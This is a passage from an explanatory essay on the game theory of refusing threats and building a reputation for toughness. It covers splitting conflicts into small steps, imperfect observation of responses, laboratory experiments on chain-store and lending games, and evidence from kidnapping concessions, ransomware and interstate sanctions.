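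A single failed threat doesn't pass this test. In another of Gauthier's stories, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. One plans to stop contributing, knowing that the other would rather maintain it alone than see it fall into disrepair. The second farmer threatens to abandon the lane too. If the first stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the second without a usable lane and worse off than if they had never made it. Gauthier had argued in 1984 that it could be rational to carry out such a threat if making it had been a good bet. He gave this up because, when the threat fails, the person who made it learns that making it left them worse off.

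Gauthier nevertheless defends carrying out a threat that belongs to a policy. His example is a firm that retaliates against every competitor that cuts prices. A particular act of retaliation may leave the firm worse off, even counting its effect on the firm's reputation. Gauthier argues that the act is still rational if the firm remains better off than it would have been without the policy.

Gauthier suggests that it may be rational to adopt a policy of resisting threats, and his test can be applied to that policy too. Suppose a policy of refusing all threats has already gained the target 20 by keeping ten threateners away, and can still gain it up to 18 more. By Gauthier's test, the target should refuse a threat if the cost of refusing, C, is no more than 38. A causal reasoner's limit is 18, because it keeps the past gain of 20 whatever it does now. The two therefore disagree about the threat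 that costs 30 to refuse.

They agree again about larger threats. Gauthier calls a threat "apocalyptic" if carrying it out would be utterly disastrous for the person who made it. Making one might look like a good bet if it were very unlikely to fail, but carrying it out after it failed would be irrational, because the disaster would outweigh everything the policy had gained or could still gain. A rational person who foresees this can't sincerely make the threat. By the same reasoning, a target can't sincerely adopt a policy of refusing even when refusal would destroy it, if it values its life more than the policy. Gauthier accepts that this may leave people unable to make a commitment that would have saved them.

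MacIntosh argues that both of Gauthier's theories end up approving the same actions as the ordinary view they were meant to replace, so they make neither promises nor threats rational. He proposes instead that an agent should change what it wants, so that carrying out the commitment serves its new aims. For a causal reasoner, such a change is like a device that binds it to refuse, and is worth adopting only before a threat arrives.

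### Splitting a large conflict into small steps

Schelling observes that people can stake their reputation on a threat only if the present issue has some continuity with later ones. If nothing else provides that continuity, they may be able to create it by dividing the issue into parts, so that one large conflict resembles a series of small ones.

His example is two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives second is tempted to cheat, so neither wants to go first. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one small contribution, and both can see what they would lose by cheating early.

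A threatener can use the same method. Schelling notes that a donor who threatens to end all foreign aid may not be believed, because ending it would hurt both sides. The donor could instead make a small cut for each small misuse of funds. The first cuts would be believable as lessons and would show that later ones would follow.

In Kreps and Wilson's model, the target can gain from splitting one encounter into many with proportionately smaller stakes, because its result depends on how many chances it has left to show that it is tough, not on how much is at stake each time. In the running example, an ordinary target that threateners think has a 1 in 10 chance of being tough gets 0 from a single encounter. If that encounter is divided into 20 equal steps, the target can expect a total of 1.70 out of a possible 2, the same as its average per round in a series of 20 full-sized rounds.

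Splitting doesn't remove the need for doubt, however. If everyone knows that the target is ordinary and how many steps there are, Selten's backward induction applies to the steps just as it does to towns. The Red Cross agreement would fail for the same reason if it were known that both donors cared only about money and knew which contribution was the last.

Schelling adds that both the act and the punishment must be divisible. The mechanical blackmail case shows how fine the division may have to be. If the $1,000 demand and the $1,000,000 harm are both split into 500 equal parts, refusing the first part costs the victim $1,998 more than paying it, but can save at most $998 later. With 2,000 parts, refusing the first costs an extra $499.50 and can save up to $999.50. Refusing could be worthwhile only with at least 1,000 parts, and few secrets can be revealed in that many parts.

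The steps must also happen one after another, so that the threatener sees each response before deciding whether to continue. If the threatener can still inflict the whole harm after the first refusal, the target faces the original threat again. A threatener with a committed threat also has no reason to divide it, because the target's reputation cannot work against an indivisible threat.

The target can sometimes break a threat into smaller ones itself, for example by keeping its assets in separate places so that no single act can destroy them all. Schelling also suggests that if the threatener can respond only on a large scale, the target can carry out a forbidden act in small steps, none of which may seem serious enough to trigger the punishment.

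But splitting a threat into smaller ones can also make extortion work where a single threat would fail. If Alice and Bob meet only once, she has no reason to spend $500 destroying his $10,000 after he refuses to pay. If she could instead destroy $1,000 at a time for $50, and Bob was unsure whether she would, destroying the first $1,000 might persuade him to pay to protect the rest.

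## Refusals and payments that others do not see

A target that has a long future and could bear to give in to a threat gains nothing by refusing unless its response changes what later threateners expect. The response can fail to do this in four ways. Perhaps no one who might threaten the target again learns of the encounter, or only the present threatener does. Outsiders may get only an unclear signal of the outcome, or they may learn that someone refused but not who it was.

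### The chance that news gets out

Let q be the probability that later threateners learn how the target responded, and suppose that otherwise they learn nothing about the encounter. A refusal then affects them only with probability q, so the most it can gain the target in future falls from ρa / (1 − ρ) to

q × ρa / (1 − ρ).

In the running example, where ρ is 0.9, a q of 1/4 reduces this limit from 18 to 4.5. The next table gives the lowest q at which refusing could be worthwhile.

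| Loss from refusing | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 27.8% | 2.5% |
| 18 | 100% | 9.1% |

Secrecy also makes conceding less harmful to the target, because a payment that nobody else hears about doesn't damage its reputation. A threatener therefore has a reason to offer to keep the payment secret.

If q is 0, a causal reasoner concedes, just as it would in its last encounter. It also concedes if the threatener will see the refusal but then forget it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) uses the example of a buyer haggling with a carpet vendor to argue that forgetting can help a player ignore an opponent's attempt to build a threatening reputation. Past refusals can't deter a threatener with no memory, though such a threatener also wastes threats on tough targets.

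When q is above 0, refusals that others do not see mostly slow the growth of a reputation. In the earlier example, six refusals were enough to end the threats to a target with a 1 in 100 chance of being tough. If each refusal has only a 1 in 4 chance of becoming public, the target may have to refuse an average of 24 threats before six refusals are public. With a ρ of 0.99, its guaranteed average payoff falls from 1.82 to 1.37.

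*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a model where people help others according to their reputations. If a person's reputation stays the same when their actions go unobserved, incomplete observation makes no significant difference to the results.

### When only the threatener knows

Secrecy, which blackmailer and victim may both want, doesn't remove the victim's reason to refuse. Kreps and Wilson found the same equilibrium for one returning threatener as for a series of new ones. A returning threatener sees every response itself, so the equilibrium holds even if no outsider finds out. As before, the target must know that the threatener loses from a refusal.

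The limit depends on what share of future threats against the target will come from the same threatener. If that share is one in five and nobody else learns of the response, the limit falls from 18 to 3.6. If other threateners have a one in four chance of hearing about it, the limit is 7.2.

A target can also have a separate reputation with each threatener. It might refuse a threatener that is likely to return and pay one that is not, since neither would learn how the target treated the other.

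### Blurred signals

Outsiders may have to guess the target's response from its consequences. Suppose they see harm after 90% of refusals and 20% of concessions, because harm sometimes has other causes. If later threateners stay away whenever they see harm, refusing rather than conceding raises the chance that they do so by 70 percentage points. The limit therefore falls from 18 to 12.6.

Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, proved that as a player becomes more patient, its equilibrium payoff approaches what it would get from a public commitment, even if others see only imperfect signals of its strategy. The result requires that different ways of playing produce different frequencies of signals, so that the signals statistically identify the strategy.

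*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2002) gives an example of how large the gain can be. A seller would earn 2 in every round if buyers knew it was committed to high quality, but they see only a good or bad signal of the quality it provides. Suppose the signal is good 90% of the time after high quality and 50% of the time after low quality. If everyone knows the seller isn't committed, its average payoff can't exceed 1.75, however patient it is. If buyers think there is a small chance that it is committed, a patient seller that isn't can expect nearly 2.

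### How small lapses use up a reputation

Cripps and colleagues also proved that such a reputation is temporary. If an ordinary player would not keep up the committed behavior in any equilibrium where everyone knew its type, its opponents will almost certainly eventually learn that it is ordinary.

When opponents see every action, a single lapse proves that the player is ordinary, so it has a strong reason never to lapse. If they see only noisy signals of its actions, a bad signal could also have come from a committed player. As evidence accumulates, each new signal changes opponents' beliefs less. Eventually a lapse barely harms the player's reputation but still gives it a higher immediate payoff than the committed action, so it sometimes lapses. Over a long period, these lapses change the frequency of bad signals, and opponents learn that the player is ordinary.

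The player can't avoid this by never lapsing. If buyers expected an ordinary seller to provide high quality every time, they would learn nothing from the signals. In equilibria where buyers respond only to the seller's reputation, the seller would then have no reason to provide high quality.

Suppose threateners are 99% sure that a target is tough, and expect an ordinary target to concede to 5% of threats. With the signals described above, one encounter without visible harm lowers the target's reputation only to 98.7%. But if the target is ordinary and concedes 5% of the time, visible harm follows 86.5% of threats, compared with 90% for a tough target. After about 740 threats, this difference would typically lower its reputation to 50%.

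A target with such a strong reputation would rarely receive 740 threats. Once p is greater than b, any threatener that loses from a refusal stays away, so the target has no chance to give in and outsiders receive no new signals. Cripps and colleagues assume that signals reveal something about the long-run player's action whatever its opponent does. The threat game doesn't meet this condition, so a target's reputation can last indefinitely if it keeps everyone away. The reputation wears out only if threats keep arriving, for example by mistake or from threateners that gain even from a refusal.

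### News that arrives without a threat

Outsiders may also learn about the target from sources unrelated to any threat, such as leaked accounts, a former employee or, for an AI system, an inspection of its workings. Dilmé and Kolb add this kind of news to the chain-store game. Everyone sees a signal about the firm's type at the end of every round, whether or not a competitor has entered. If the firm is ordinary, these signals tend to lower its reputation, so any reputation it gains by fighting gradually fades.

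They prove that in a long enough finite series, even a tiny doubt deters all early competitors only if the cost of fighting is below a threshold. Above this threshold, a firm with a weak enough initial reputation faces entry in the first round, however long the series, and the expected share of rounds in which an ordinary firm faces entry approaches 100% as the series grows.

This threshold remains finite no matter how patient the firm is, because a fight deters competitors only until the news has worn down the firm's reputation, and patience doesn't lengthen that period.

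In the numerical example, the news is a number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, centred on 1 for a tough firm and 0 for an ordinary one. The firm gains 1 from each round without entry and loses 5 by fighting, a loss too large for full deterrence.

In the running example, the same news would put the threshold for a very patient target between 4.2 and 9.8. Without news, a target with a ρ of 0.99 could have a reason to refuse a threat even if it would lose up to 198 by refusing. A target loses only 1 by refusing an ordinary threat, so a reasonably patient target could still deter ordinary threats.

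The result depends on how informative the news is. Kreps and Wilson's result holds again if the news reveals almost nothing. If it reveals nearly everything, each round resembles a single encounter. The result also requires the series to have a known end. Dilmé and Kolb note that in an endless series, full deterrence can be an equilibrium whatever the news.

### Observers who misread the signals

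All of these results assume that observers know how signals relate to actions. *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring* (Deb and Ishii, 2025) gives examples in which observers are unsure of this. In some equilibria of these examples, the long-run player gets much less than it would from a public commitment, even though its opponents think it may be committed.

A tiny mistake in buyers' beliefs can be as damaging as uncertainty. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, returns to the seller whose high quality produces a good signal 90% of the time. Suppose buyers believe that a committed seller would produce one 91% of the time. A long record of 90% then looks more like an ordinary seller's than a committed one's. Vong proves that, however small the mistake, a sufficiently patient ordinary seller can't get more than it could if everyone knew its type (1.75 in the example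 above).

But a small mistake takes a long time to matter. With rates of 90% and 91%, buyers need about 3,900 observations before their odds that the seller is committed fall tenfold, even if they expect an ordinary seller to provide high quality every time. A less patient seller could collect most of its gains before then. Vong also shows that the reputation survives if buyers consider at least one kind of committed seller whose expected record matches what they see.

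Vong suggests that competitors might attribute a firm's record to demand instead of toughness. Extortionists could make a similar mistake if they thought a target was harmed by bad luck when it had actually refused to pay.

### Commitments that others cannot clearly see

Sometimes outsiders see every response clearly but are unsure what the target has committed itself to do. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, study a chain store that has a small chance of being able to commit to a plan. If it can, it chooses at the start a plan that fixes whether it will fight in each town. Competitors then get a signal of the plan that is nearly always right, although any plan could produce any signal.

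This small imperfection brings back Selten's paradox. In the only sequential equilibrium, every competitor enters and the chain store never fights, even if it was able to bind itself.

The first step in the argument is that competitors learn nothing from the signal. In equilibrium they already know which plan a store that can bind itself would choose, so they attribute any other signal to error. An ordinary store announces the same plan at no cost, so the signal doesn't reveal whether a store can bind itself either.

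Now suppose the plan includes some fights, the last of them in town k. The proof then continues as follows:

1. After town k, neither type fights, so every later competitor enters. An ordinary store therefore has nothing to gain by fighting in town k and tolerates entry there.
2. If the store has followed the plan so far, the competitor in town k must stay out. Otherwise, a store that can bind itself would have done better to plan to tolerate entry there.
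3. An ordinary store wants to keep that competitor out, so it copies the plan in all the earlier towns.
4. Because both types have behaved identically, the competitor in town k has learned nothing from the record. It still thinks the store is unlikely to be bound, so it enters.

The last step contradicts the second, so the plan can't include any fights.

This argument applies to a target that weighs what it would lose by refusing before it binds itself. It does not apply to Kreps and Wilson's tough target, which prefers to refuse, or to Milgrom and Roberts's, which refuses automatically. If threateners think there is any chance the target is one of these types, a record of refusals is again evidence, and a patient enough target can still build a reputation.

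Adolph and Wolfstetter also acknowledge that their model does not allow the store to commit to a plan that leaves some fights to chance. In a related game with no uncertainty about types, such plans allow a second equilibrium in which commitment is still valuable.

### Targets that look alike

If threateners learn that someone refused but not who, the benefit of the refusal is spread over all the targets who might have refused. Suppose threateners cannot tell 20 targets apart and threaten one at random each round. With a ρ of 0.9, a refusal that ended all later threats would be worth 18 to the group but only 0.9 to the target that refused. Since refusing lowers that target's immediate payoff by 1, a purely self-interested causal reasoner concedes.

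A record attached to each target would solve this problem, even if it held very little information. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) studies people who interact once when young and once when old, with different partners. The second partner sees only whether the person carries a mark of bad conduct. This can be enough to deter the young from behaving badly, although nobody knows their identity or the rest of their history.

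A public register of targets that had paid could work in the same way. Threateners would look for targets on the register, so targets would have a reason not to pay. The paper warns, however, that a system that clears records to appear forgiving may destroy this incentive. A target that can start again under a new name after paying effectively clears its own record.

### Short memories

Opponents may also be unable to see old refusals. In *Limited Records and Reputation*, Liu and Skrzypacz (2009) studied a long-run player whose opponents see only its last K actions. They found a minimum payoff that the player can expect at every point in the game, not only at the start. A short record can therefore make a reputation more durable, because opponents eventually stop seeing a lapse.

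*Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2022) shows that a seller can benefit from its reputation even when buyers see only one past round. In the model, buyers see how often the seller made high or low effort in the last K rounds, but not in what order, and they don't know how long the game has lasted. If effort costs the seller less when buyers trust it, a patient seller can get at least its commitment payoff in every equilibrium, for any K.

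The proof relies on the fact that a target never gains by spoiling a clean record and restoring it later. Suppose threateners see only the previous round and make a threat only if the target conceded in it. A target with a clean record and a ρ of 0.9 unexpectedly receives a threat. If it refuses, it gets −1 now and 2 in every later round, a total of 17. If it concedes now and restores its record by refusing the next threat, its total is 15.3. A target that is willing to restore its record would therefore rather keep it clean, so a clean record is good evidence that it will refuse again.

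A longer memory can encourage lapses. If buyers expect one lapse in every 100 rounds and have already seen one in the last 100, they think another is unlikely in the current round and keep buying. Similarly, threateners who saw one concession among 99 refusals might still stay away, so the target could concede occasionally.

Pei's buyers see the seller's effort in every round, whereas threateners see no new responses from a target that everyone leaves alone. They may still learn something from the fact that earlier threateners stayed away. In another of Pei's papers, *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020), opponents see their predecessors' choices and a private signal of the long-run player's current action, but none of that player's past actions. If the signal is informative enough, a patient player can still get its commitment payoff.

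Without such indirect evidence, fading memories can do much more harm. *Essays on reputation and repeated games* considers opponents who see a random sample of past rounds and are less likely to see older ones. If the chance of seeing a round drops quickly enough as it ages, the long-run player always does what is best for it in the current round, which for a target means conceding. In the running example, the limit falls from 18 to 8.5 if each later threatener is only 90% as likely as the one before it to hear of a refusal and infers nothing from what the others did. If the chance halves each time instead, the limit is 1.6.

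### Records that the target can erase

A target might hide its payments while leaving its refusals visible. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2023) examines a firm that can cheaply erase evidence of low quality, for example by bribing customers to delete bad reviews. An honest firm always provides high quality and never erases anything. Consumers can see the remaining record, but not how much is missing or how old the firm is.

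Being able to erase bad evidence leaves the firm worse off. Since a firm may have erased its bad records, consumers judge it by the length of its good record. They expect an old honest firm to have a long one, so a short record makes a firm look dishonest. If firms typically last a long time, a new firm must provide high quality for many rounds before consumers trust it.

But an ordinary firm will not work for that long without a reward. It could provide low quality, erase the evidence and be no worse off in the next round, so it will work only if each good review quickly improves its prospects. This limits how long it can take to build a full reputation. If firms live long enough, consumers need more time than this limit allows. Pei proves that an ordinary firm's average payoff then falls close to the minimum it can secure for itself, even if most firms are honest.

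The proof does not carry over directly to threats. Pei assumes that providing high quality always costs the firm something and that no opponent can stop others from learning about it. A target loses nothing by planning to refuse while nobody threatens it, and if a threatener stays away, others learn nothing about that plan. But threateners would have the same reason to distrust a short record of refusals if the target could have hidden its payments. A target that could prove it had hidden no payments would gain more from each refusal.

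*Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) applies the idea of erasable records to a large population of strangers. Players almost never meet the same partner twice, or anyone connected with a past partner, so a partner's record is the only information they have about that partner.

### Renewing the doubt

A target that has revealed itself to be ordinary may regain a reputation if its type can change. Cripps and colleagues recommend that models of lasting reputations include a process that keeps renewing doubt about a player's type. For example, suppose a company has a 5% chance of replacing its managers in each round, and new managers have a 10% chance of being tough. Even after a concession, threateners must then allow for a 1 in 200 chance that the company will be tough in the next round.

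*Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) lists several mechanisms that can sustain a reputation in the long run, including changing types, opponents with limited memories, and competition between long-run players. Its own model adds deliberate replacement by voters, who observe a politician's performance imperfectly and decide whether to keep them. Some politicians always work hard, while opportunists may not.

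If opportunists care enough about staying in office, there is an equilibrium in which all politicians work hard, but in others opportunists keep shirking from time to time. If no equilibrium can make opportunists work hard all the time, voters eventually replace every opportunist they elect and settle on a politician who always works hard.

Threateners can't replace their target in this way, and they would prefer a target that gives in. But a company's owners could keep replacing managers who pay extortionists until they found one who preferred to refuse. The company would then no longer need to imitate a tough type, though outsiders would still need some way to learn that its manager had changed.

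## Evidence from experiments and from real extortion

Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium predicts who gives way, in which round and how often. Economists can test these predictions by having volunteers play the game and paying them according to its payoffs. Real extortion is harder to study because researchers don't control what the parties know or want, and many of the parties hide what they did.

### Lending to a borrower with a record

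Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, used loans instead of threats. In each of eight rounds, a lender decides whether to make a loan, and if so, the borrower repays or defaults. Each lender knows what happened in the earlier rounds. Camerer, Ho and Chong give the payoffs in *Behavioural Game Theory*.

| What happens | Lender | Normal borrower | Honest borrower |
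|---|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Loan, and the borrower repays | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Loan, and the borrower defaults | −100 | 150 | 0 |

Borrowers usually had the normal payoffs, but lenders knew there was a small chance of meeting an honest one. Repaying corresponds to refusing a threat, because it lowers a normal borrower's payoff by 90 in the current round but protects the borrower's reputation with the next lender. The analogy is imperfect because a good reputation attracts lenders, so a trusted borrower has to prove itself again in every round. A target feared for refusing threats doesn't have to do this, since its reputation keeps threateners away.

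In equilibrium, normal borrowers repay in the early rounds and default more and more often towards the end. After many repetitions of the eight-round game, the volunteers played roughly this way, except that borrowers repaid for longer and more often than the theory predicts.

Camerer and Weigelt found that this extra repayment would be rational if lenders added a "homemade" probability of 17% that the borrower preferred to repay to the probability the experimenters had created. That is large by the theory's standards. With these payoffs, a loan is worth making only if the chance of repayment is at least 11/14. By Kreps and Wilson's method, lending in the first of eight rounds then requires a probability of at least (11/14)⁸, or about 15%, that the borrower is honest. The homemade 17% would be enough to start the lending even if the experimenters had created no honest borrowers.

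Camerer, Ho and Chong report that the pattern became clearer as players gained practice over many sequences of the game, until lenders always lent in the early rounds and rarely did in the late ones. Normal borrowers rarely defaulted early, but usually did if they got a loan in the seventh or eighth round.

Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, obtained similar results with the same payoffs and then changed what borrowers could earn. The theory makes an odd prediction about such changes. In the threat game, an ordinary target's chance of refusing depends on p, b and the number of rounds left, but not on a, the value to the target of being left alone. If a rises, the target should refuse as often as before, while threateners in the last rounds should stay away less often, since they do so with probability 1/a. Ochs and Neral found that players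 responded systematically to the new payoffs, but not in the direction the theory predicts. Homemade doubts of the kind Camerer and Weigelt proposed could not explain the response.

So the experiments support the theory's general predictions better than its detailed ones. A causal reasoner can expect to influence observers by acting at a loss to itself, but it should be wary of using the equilibrium formulas to calculate the size of that influence.

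### Price wars for small change

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had volunteers play the chain-store game, with one monopolist facing eight entrants in turn. In any single round, a weak monopolist did best by giving way and a strong one by fighting. Weak monopolists often fought the early entrants, even when the experimenters had created no strong ones.

Without strong monopolists, this is Selten's original game, in which backward induction implies that nobody ever fights. These players behaved much as Selten had expected people to. They may have been following routine and imagination, as he supposed, or suspected that some monopolists enjoyed fighting. That suspicion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Jung and colleagues rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's predictions and also found important departures from more general sequential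 equilibrium models.

Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, used the same payoffs to test whether people fight more when they have more entrants still to face. They recruited volunteers at Princeton University, who earned between $18 and $30 for just under an hour. Each defender faced either four or eight entrants and played the whole series four times. Entrants knew that one defender in three was committed, meaning its payoffs made fighting the better choice in every round.

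An uncommitted defender got 300 points for each entrant that stayed out, 160 for each one it gave way to and 70 for each one it fought. It would earn 1,280 points by giving way to all eight, but 1,480 by fighting the first four if that kept out the rest.

According to the model, a defender with eight entrants ahead should always fight any of the first three that enter, and none of those three should enter. A defender with only four ahead should sometimes give way from the start, and about 36% of entrants should enter as long as nobody has seen it give way.

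The length of the series made much less difference than this. More than 80% of first entrants came in during the four-entrant game, as did the vast majority in the eight-entrant game. Most uncommitted defenders gave way to the first entrant. Those facing eight entrants fought the first one 24 percentage points less often than those facing four, the opposite of what the model predicts.

Deterrence appeared later than the model predicts. From the third round on, entrants tended to stay out if the defender had never backed down, even in the short game, where they had less reason to under the model. Entrants who had seen the defender back down were significantly more likely to enter.

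### Why some players never fought and others fought too long

Many uncommitted defenders either gave way nearly every time or fought nearly every time, a split that the averages hide. One of those who gave way advised future players to "pick whatever option gives you 160 every time". This is the right calculation for a single encounter, but in a series it leaves out how later entrants will act after seeing the concession, which a causal reasoner has to count.

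As they repeated the game, some defenders learned to fight early entrants more often. One explained that after a fight in the first period, later entrants would think the defender was strong and stay away. But even in the fourth repetition, defenders facing eight entrants gave way to the first one about half the time.

When Tingley and Walter ran the game with a single round, uncommitted defenders chose to fight only 8% of the time, so a simple liking for fights does not explain the results. The experimenters had asked defenders to choose a response before they knew whether the entrant would come in. This is similar to Trockel's reordering of the game, where deterrence can be an equilibrium without any uncertainty about payoffs. The order of choice seems not to have mattered either, since people in a single-round comparison behaved almost identically when they chose after seeing the entrant's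 move.

Near the end of the game, defenders who had not yet backed down fought more often than the model predicts. Jung and colleagues had found that half of their inexperienced weak monopolists with a clean record still fought in the second-to-last round. Tingley and Walter's defenders fought even more often, generally giving way only to the last entrant.

This late fighting may not have lowered the defenders' payoffs much. Fighting in the second-to-last round loses the defender 90 but gains it 140 if the last entrant stays out as a result, so it breaks even if it makes entry 64 percentage points less likely. It does so in equilibrium, where the last entrant always comes in after a concession and comes in 36% of the time after a fight. Against entrants who play as predicted, a defender who always fights in that round therefore does no worse than one who sometimes gives way. Tingley and Walter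 likewise suggest that players learned little about the late rounds because mistakes there lowered their payoffs only slightly and were hard to notice.

The first entrants' behavior is harder to explain, since it hardly changed with practice. They may have guessed, correctly, that some defenders would give way. Some entrants also resented the payoffs, which gave an entrant 95 points for staying out and the defender 300. A threatener with a grudge like this gains something from a threat even if the target refuses, so the target needs a stronger reputation to deter them.

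### Teaching threateners by experience

Chong, Camerer and Ho (2005), in *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, explain such results without assuming that everyone reasons about hidden types. In their model, some short-run players learn from experience which choices have worked well. Some long-run players look only at the current round, while others foresee how their opponents will learn and act to teach them. The model fitted data from 28 sessions of lending and entry games much better than the standard equilibrium did. Most long-run players turned out to be teachers, and the short-run players became more sophisticated with experience.

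In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, an early refusal does not change p, the probability the threatener assigns to the target being tough. It only prevents the collapse in p that would follow a concession. A threatener who learns from experience, by contrast, becomes less inclined to make threats each time it sees one fail. It does not have to believe that tough targets exist, so the target can gain by refusing even if its payoffs are common knowledge.

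But threateners who learn this way have to see some refusals first. In the 20-round example with a 1 in 10 chance of a tough target, an ordinary target goes 17 rounds without a threat and can expect a total of 34. If the first two threateners test the target anyway, as the first entrants did in the laboratory, it gets −1 instead of 2 in each of those rounds and its expected total falls to 28, still far better than the 0 it would get by conceding throughout.

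### Hostages

Terrorist kidnappings resemble the threat game more than loans do. A group seizes someone, demands money or the release of prisoners, and can usually learn how other governments have answered such demands.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They modeled the number of kidnappings in each period as varying randomly around an underlying rate that could shift at certain dates. They estimated that terrorists' negotiating successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013.

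If these figures measure cause and effect, withholding the concessions would have prevented 39% to 47% of the kidnappings in the later period. In the running example, with a ρ of 0.9, a refusal that made every later threat 39% to 47% less likely could be worth a loss about 7 to 8 times the usual one, compared with 18 times if it stopped threats altogether. The estimates for the longer period would lower this multiple to between 4 and 7. Deterrence of this size gives a government an ordinary causal reason to refuse many demands, but not all.

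The figures may not measure cause and effect, because governments do not choose at random when to concede. A group strong enough to win a concession might have kidnapped more people anyway, and a wave of kidnappings may push a government into paying. Secret payments could bias the comparison in the other direction. If kidnappers know that an officially firm government pays in private, they will take its citizens more often, and refusal will look less effective than it is.

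Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert at the American research organisation RAND, has called the evidence that an official "no concessions" policy deters kidnappers "meager and unconvincing", according to The Times of Israel. He still thinks that states have very sound reasons to refuse concessions, and that the best way to reduce kidnapping is to destroy the organisations that do it.

Jenkins could be right, and so could Brandt and colleagues, because concessions may encourage kidnapping even if announcing a policy against them does little to discourage it. Kidnappers may not believe the announcement, or may expect a family or an employer to pay where the government will not. A group that wants publicity may gain from taking a hostage even if nobody pays. In the model, such a group has a b greater than 1, so no reputation can deter it. Brandt and colleagues also found that deaths among the terrorists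 generally did not reduce kidnappings, which they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups. A refusal is unlikely to deter threateners who care so little about their own losses.

The person deciding whether to pay may also have no reputation to protect. A government can expect more of its citizens to be kidnapped, but a hostage's family will probably never hear from the kidnappers again. If the family pays, most of the harm falls on strangers from the same country, so a self-interested causal reasoner in the family's position would pay.

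### Ransomware and the worth of paying

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In May 2017, a program called WannaCry, which investigators linked to North Korea, struck 230,000 computers in 150 countries and demanded $300 to $600 for each. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion between states, reports that after a week only about 300 victims had paid, little more than one in a thousand. Their payments totaled about $95,000.

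Reputation had little to do with this apparent mass refusal. A program that spreads by itself does not select victims by their record, so no victim could expect to be spared next time for refusing. Victims also doubted that paying would recover their files, with good reason, since the attackers made little effort to restore them. Another program, NotPetya, spread the following month with no working way to unlock the files, and the two attacks together brought in barely $100,000. When attackers demanded $76,000 from Baltimore in 2019, the mayor refused partly because nobody could guarantee that payment would work.

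Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, states that the force of a threat depends on how much more likely the harm is if the target refuses than if it complies. So a threat that the threatener will carry out in either case has no force.

Suppose that a refusal always leads to a harm H, and that paying the demand d averts it with probability v. Considering the present encounter alone, a causal reasoner pays only if

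v × H > d.

A WannaCry victim with files worth $3,000 should therefore have paid $300 only if the chance of recovering them was above 10%. In the running example, the target loses 3 if it refuses and 2 if it concedes, so it needs to be at least two-thirds sure that conceding will work. In the mechanical blackmail case, where the demand is a thousandth of the harm, a chance of one in a thousand would be enough. Distrust protects targets best against threateners who demand a lot compared with the harm they threaten.

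A low rate of payment is therefore poor evidence that victims are trying to deter anyone. The factors that make payment more likely also concern the current attack rather than future ones. Victims tend to pay when the ransom is relatively small, when they need the data at once, as a hospital does, or when insurance covers the ransom. Insurance can encourage payment because the victim makes the decision and the insurer pays. Schelling, by contrast, expected an insurance company to bargain harder than a private citizen because it has future cases to consider.

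Secret payments make it harder to tell whether paying invites further attacks. A company that pays secretly protects its reputation with outsiders, but the attackers know it paid and can return or tell others. Figures based on public reports will miss these payments and may also miss repeat attacks, since a victim that hid the first payment has a reason to hide the second. If payers were attacked again more often than refusers, that would fit the theory of reputation, but payers' weaker security or more urgent need for their data could also explain it.

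### Separatists, rival states and the fear of further demands

A government facing several separatist movements is in much the same position as the chain store. The movements make similar demands on it, and each can watch what happens to the others. Tingley and Walter cite Walter's earlier finding that governments with a reputation for toughness could deter future separatists.

Studies of conflicts between states give less support to the effect of reputation. Tingley and Walter report that Snyder and Diesing, Mercer, and Press all found that reputations had no apparent influence on how state leaders behaved, even when leaders believed that reputations would matter.

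The two findings need not conflict. Tingley and Walter define a reputation for resolve as a belief that a player who fought before will fight again in a sufficiently similar situation. Two secession movements in one country are often similar enough, whereas two international crises may differ in the territory, allies and weapons involved. If leaders can see how strong an opponent is and how much it has at stake, they learn little more from how it acted in an earlier, different dispute. In the model, this means that threateners are almost sure of the target's payoffs in the present round.

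Tingley and Walter draw another explanation from their experiment. Most of the first challengers entered, and defenders fought them less often than the model predicts, so a study of early encounters alone would have found much weaker signs of reputation than a study of later ones. Selection is also a problem. When a reputation keeps challengers away, no crisis occurs, so a list of crises contains mostly cases in which reputation had already failed.

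*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* argues that states often defy threats because they expect to be punished even if they comply, and that this worries them more than becoming known as easy to coerce.

One of its examples is South Africa, whose government refused in the 1970s and 1980s to sign the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons because it believed that sanctions over apartheid would continue whatever it did about its weapons. Recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with advisers show that in the 1990s the Iraqi government tried to admit only what it thought its opponents already knew. It stopped making concessions once Saddam had decided that nothing would lift the sanctions.

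Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, after American and British officials had spent months privately showing Muammar Qaddafi's government how much they already knew. The book uses this case and Iraq's to separate a target's fear of revealing secrets from its fear of looking weak. Telling a target what you know means it reveals less by conceding, but doesn't protect its reputation for toughness. Both leaders made concessions after learning how much their opponents knew, so the fear of revealing secrets seems to have held them back more.

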